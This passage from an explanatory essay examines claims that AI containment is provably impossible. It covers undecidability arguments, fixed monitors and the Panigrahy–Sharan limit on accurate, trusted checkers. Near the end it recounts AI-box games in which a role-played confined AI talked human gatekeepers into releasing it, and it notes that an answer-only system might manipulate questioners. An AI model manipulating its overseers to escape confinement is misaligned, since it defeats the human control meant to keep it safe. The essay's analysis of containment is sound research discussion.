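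Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every checker that finishes, arguing that none can inspect infinitely many inputs. But a checker doesn't have to try inputs one at a time. If it finds that a program has no command to open the valve and no other way to do so, it has covered every input at once. The eleven-state monitor that limited the pump controller to ten transitions would work equally well on a far more capable program.

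The argument also assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, but designers don't have to allow this. A chain of supervisors can end in a small, fixed monitor that people have proved correct.

Such a monitor can enforce only simple rules, such as a step limit or a ban on certain commands. Recognising a manipulative email takes a more capable judge, and it is reasonable to ask who checks that judge. But even a judge that never changes can be wrong about an email, so the main problem is judging emails correctly, which Gumbau Mezquita's theorems don't cover.

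Gumbau Mezquita distinguishes being unverifiable from being unsafe. Whether a particular system will ever go wrong is an empirical question that cannot be settled in advance by a general theorem.

### Accurate, trusted and as capable as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove a limit that applies to AI systems used as checkers. They define three properties:

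- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, although it may say "don't know".
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. The proof resembles the earlier one about a checker that may answer "don't know", but it uses a record of the system's work. Let A be an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input, and consider this program:

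```
program Godel(P, T):
    if T is a valid record of a run in which A approves P:
        run P on the input (P, T)
        return a different answer
    else:
        halt
```

1. If A is accurate, Godel halts on every input, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts.
2. A can never approve Godel. If it did, there would be a record T of that run, and Godel would have to return a different answer from its own on the input (Godel, T).
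3. People who trust A can follow step 1 and conclude that Godel always halts. They have therefore solved a problem that A can't solve.

Because Godel examines a finished record and doesn't run A itself, the proof also covers systems that make random choices or sometimes never answer.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to checking whether a program ever enters a harmful state, provided that A always halts and never enters such a state itself. They also show that the limit remains for a system that gives probabilities and is allowed to be wrong by up to 0.25. If such a system always halts, there is a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99, yet the system must always answer "don't know" when asked about it.

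The result sounds like a proof that people can reason in ways that machines can't, but the paper says this isn't its aim. The human proof that Godel halts depends on assuming that A is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could give the same proof.

The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict. A system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis still doesn't qualify if it misses a single problem that a person can solve. Panigrahy and Sharan note that their results concern the worst case, and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

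If A decides which programs may run, it can block any program for which it returns "don't know". It will then block some harmless programs that people could have approved, but the theorem doesn't force it to allow a harmful one.

### What remains of the impossibility claim

No algorithm can examine every program and input in advance and certify exactly the harmless ones. None of the objections changes this, and a more intelligent checker would face the same limit, because an AI checker is also a program. Anyone who wants a system certified before it runs has to restrict the kinds of systems they accept, tolerate the rejection of some harmless ones, or find a proof for their particular system.

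A theorem that ruled out every form of containment would have to be much stronger than the undecidability result, and it would be false for a narrowly defined harm, such as opening a particular valve. If a computer has no connection to the valve and no other way to affect it, no program on that computer can open it, however intelligent the program is and whether or not anyone can predict what it will do.

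But people want to use what an AI system produces, and every useful output is a way to affect the world. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this problem before their theorem. They note that complete isolation would forgo the AI's benefits. They also note that a system which only answers questions might manipulate the people who ask them, so one proposal is to allow only yes-or-no answers.

Fox mentions five experiments reported in 2002, in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to persuade a "gatekeeper" to release it, using only a text chat. Yudkowsky succeeded in three. These informal games between people are evidence that a gatekeeper can be persuaded. A gatekeeper with a perfect halting decider would have the same weakness, so the games are not a reason to expect containment to be undecidable, though Fox treats them as one.
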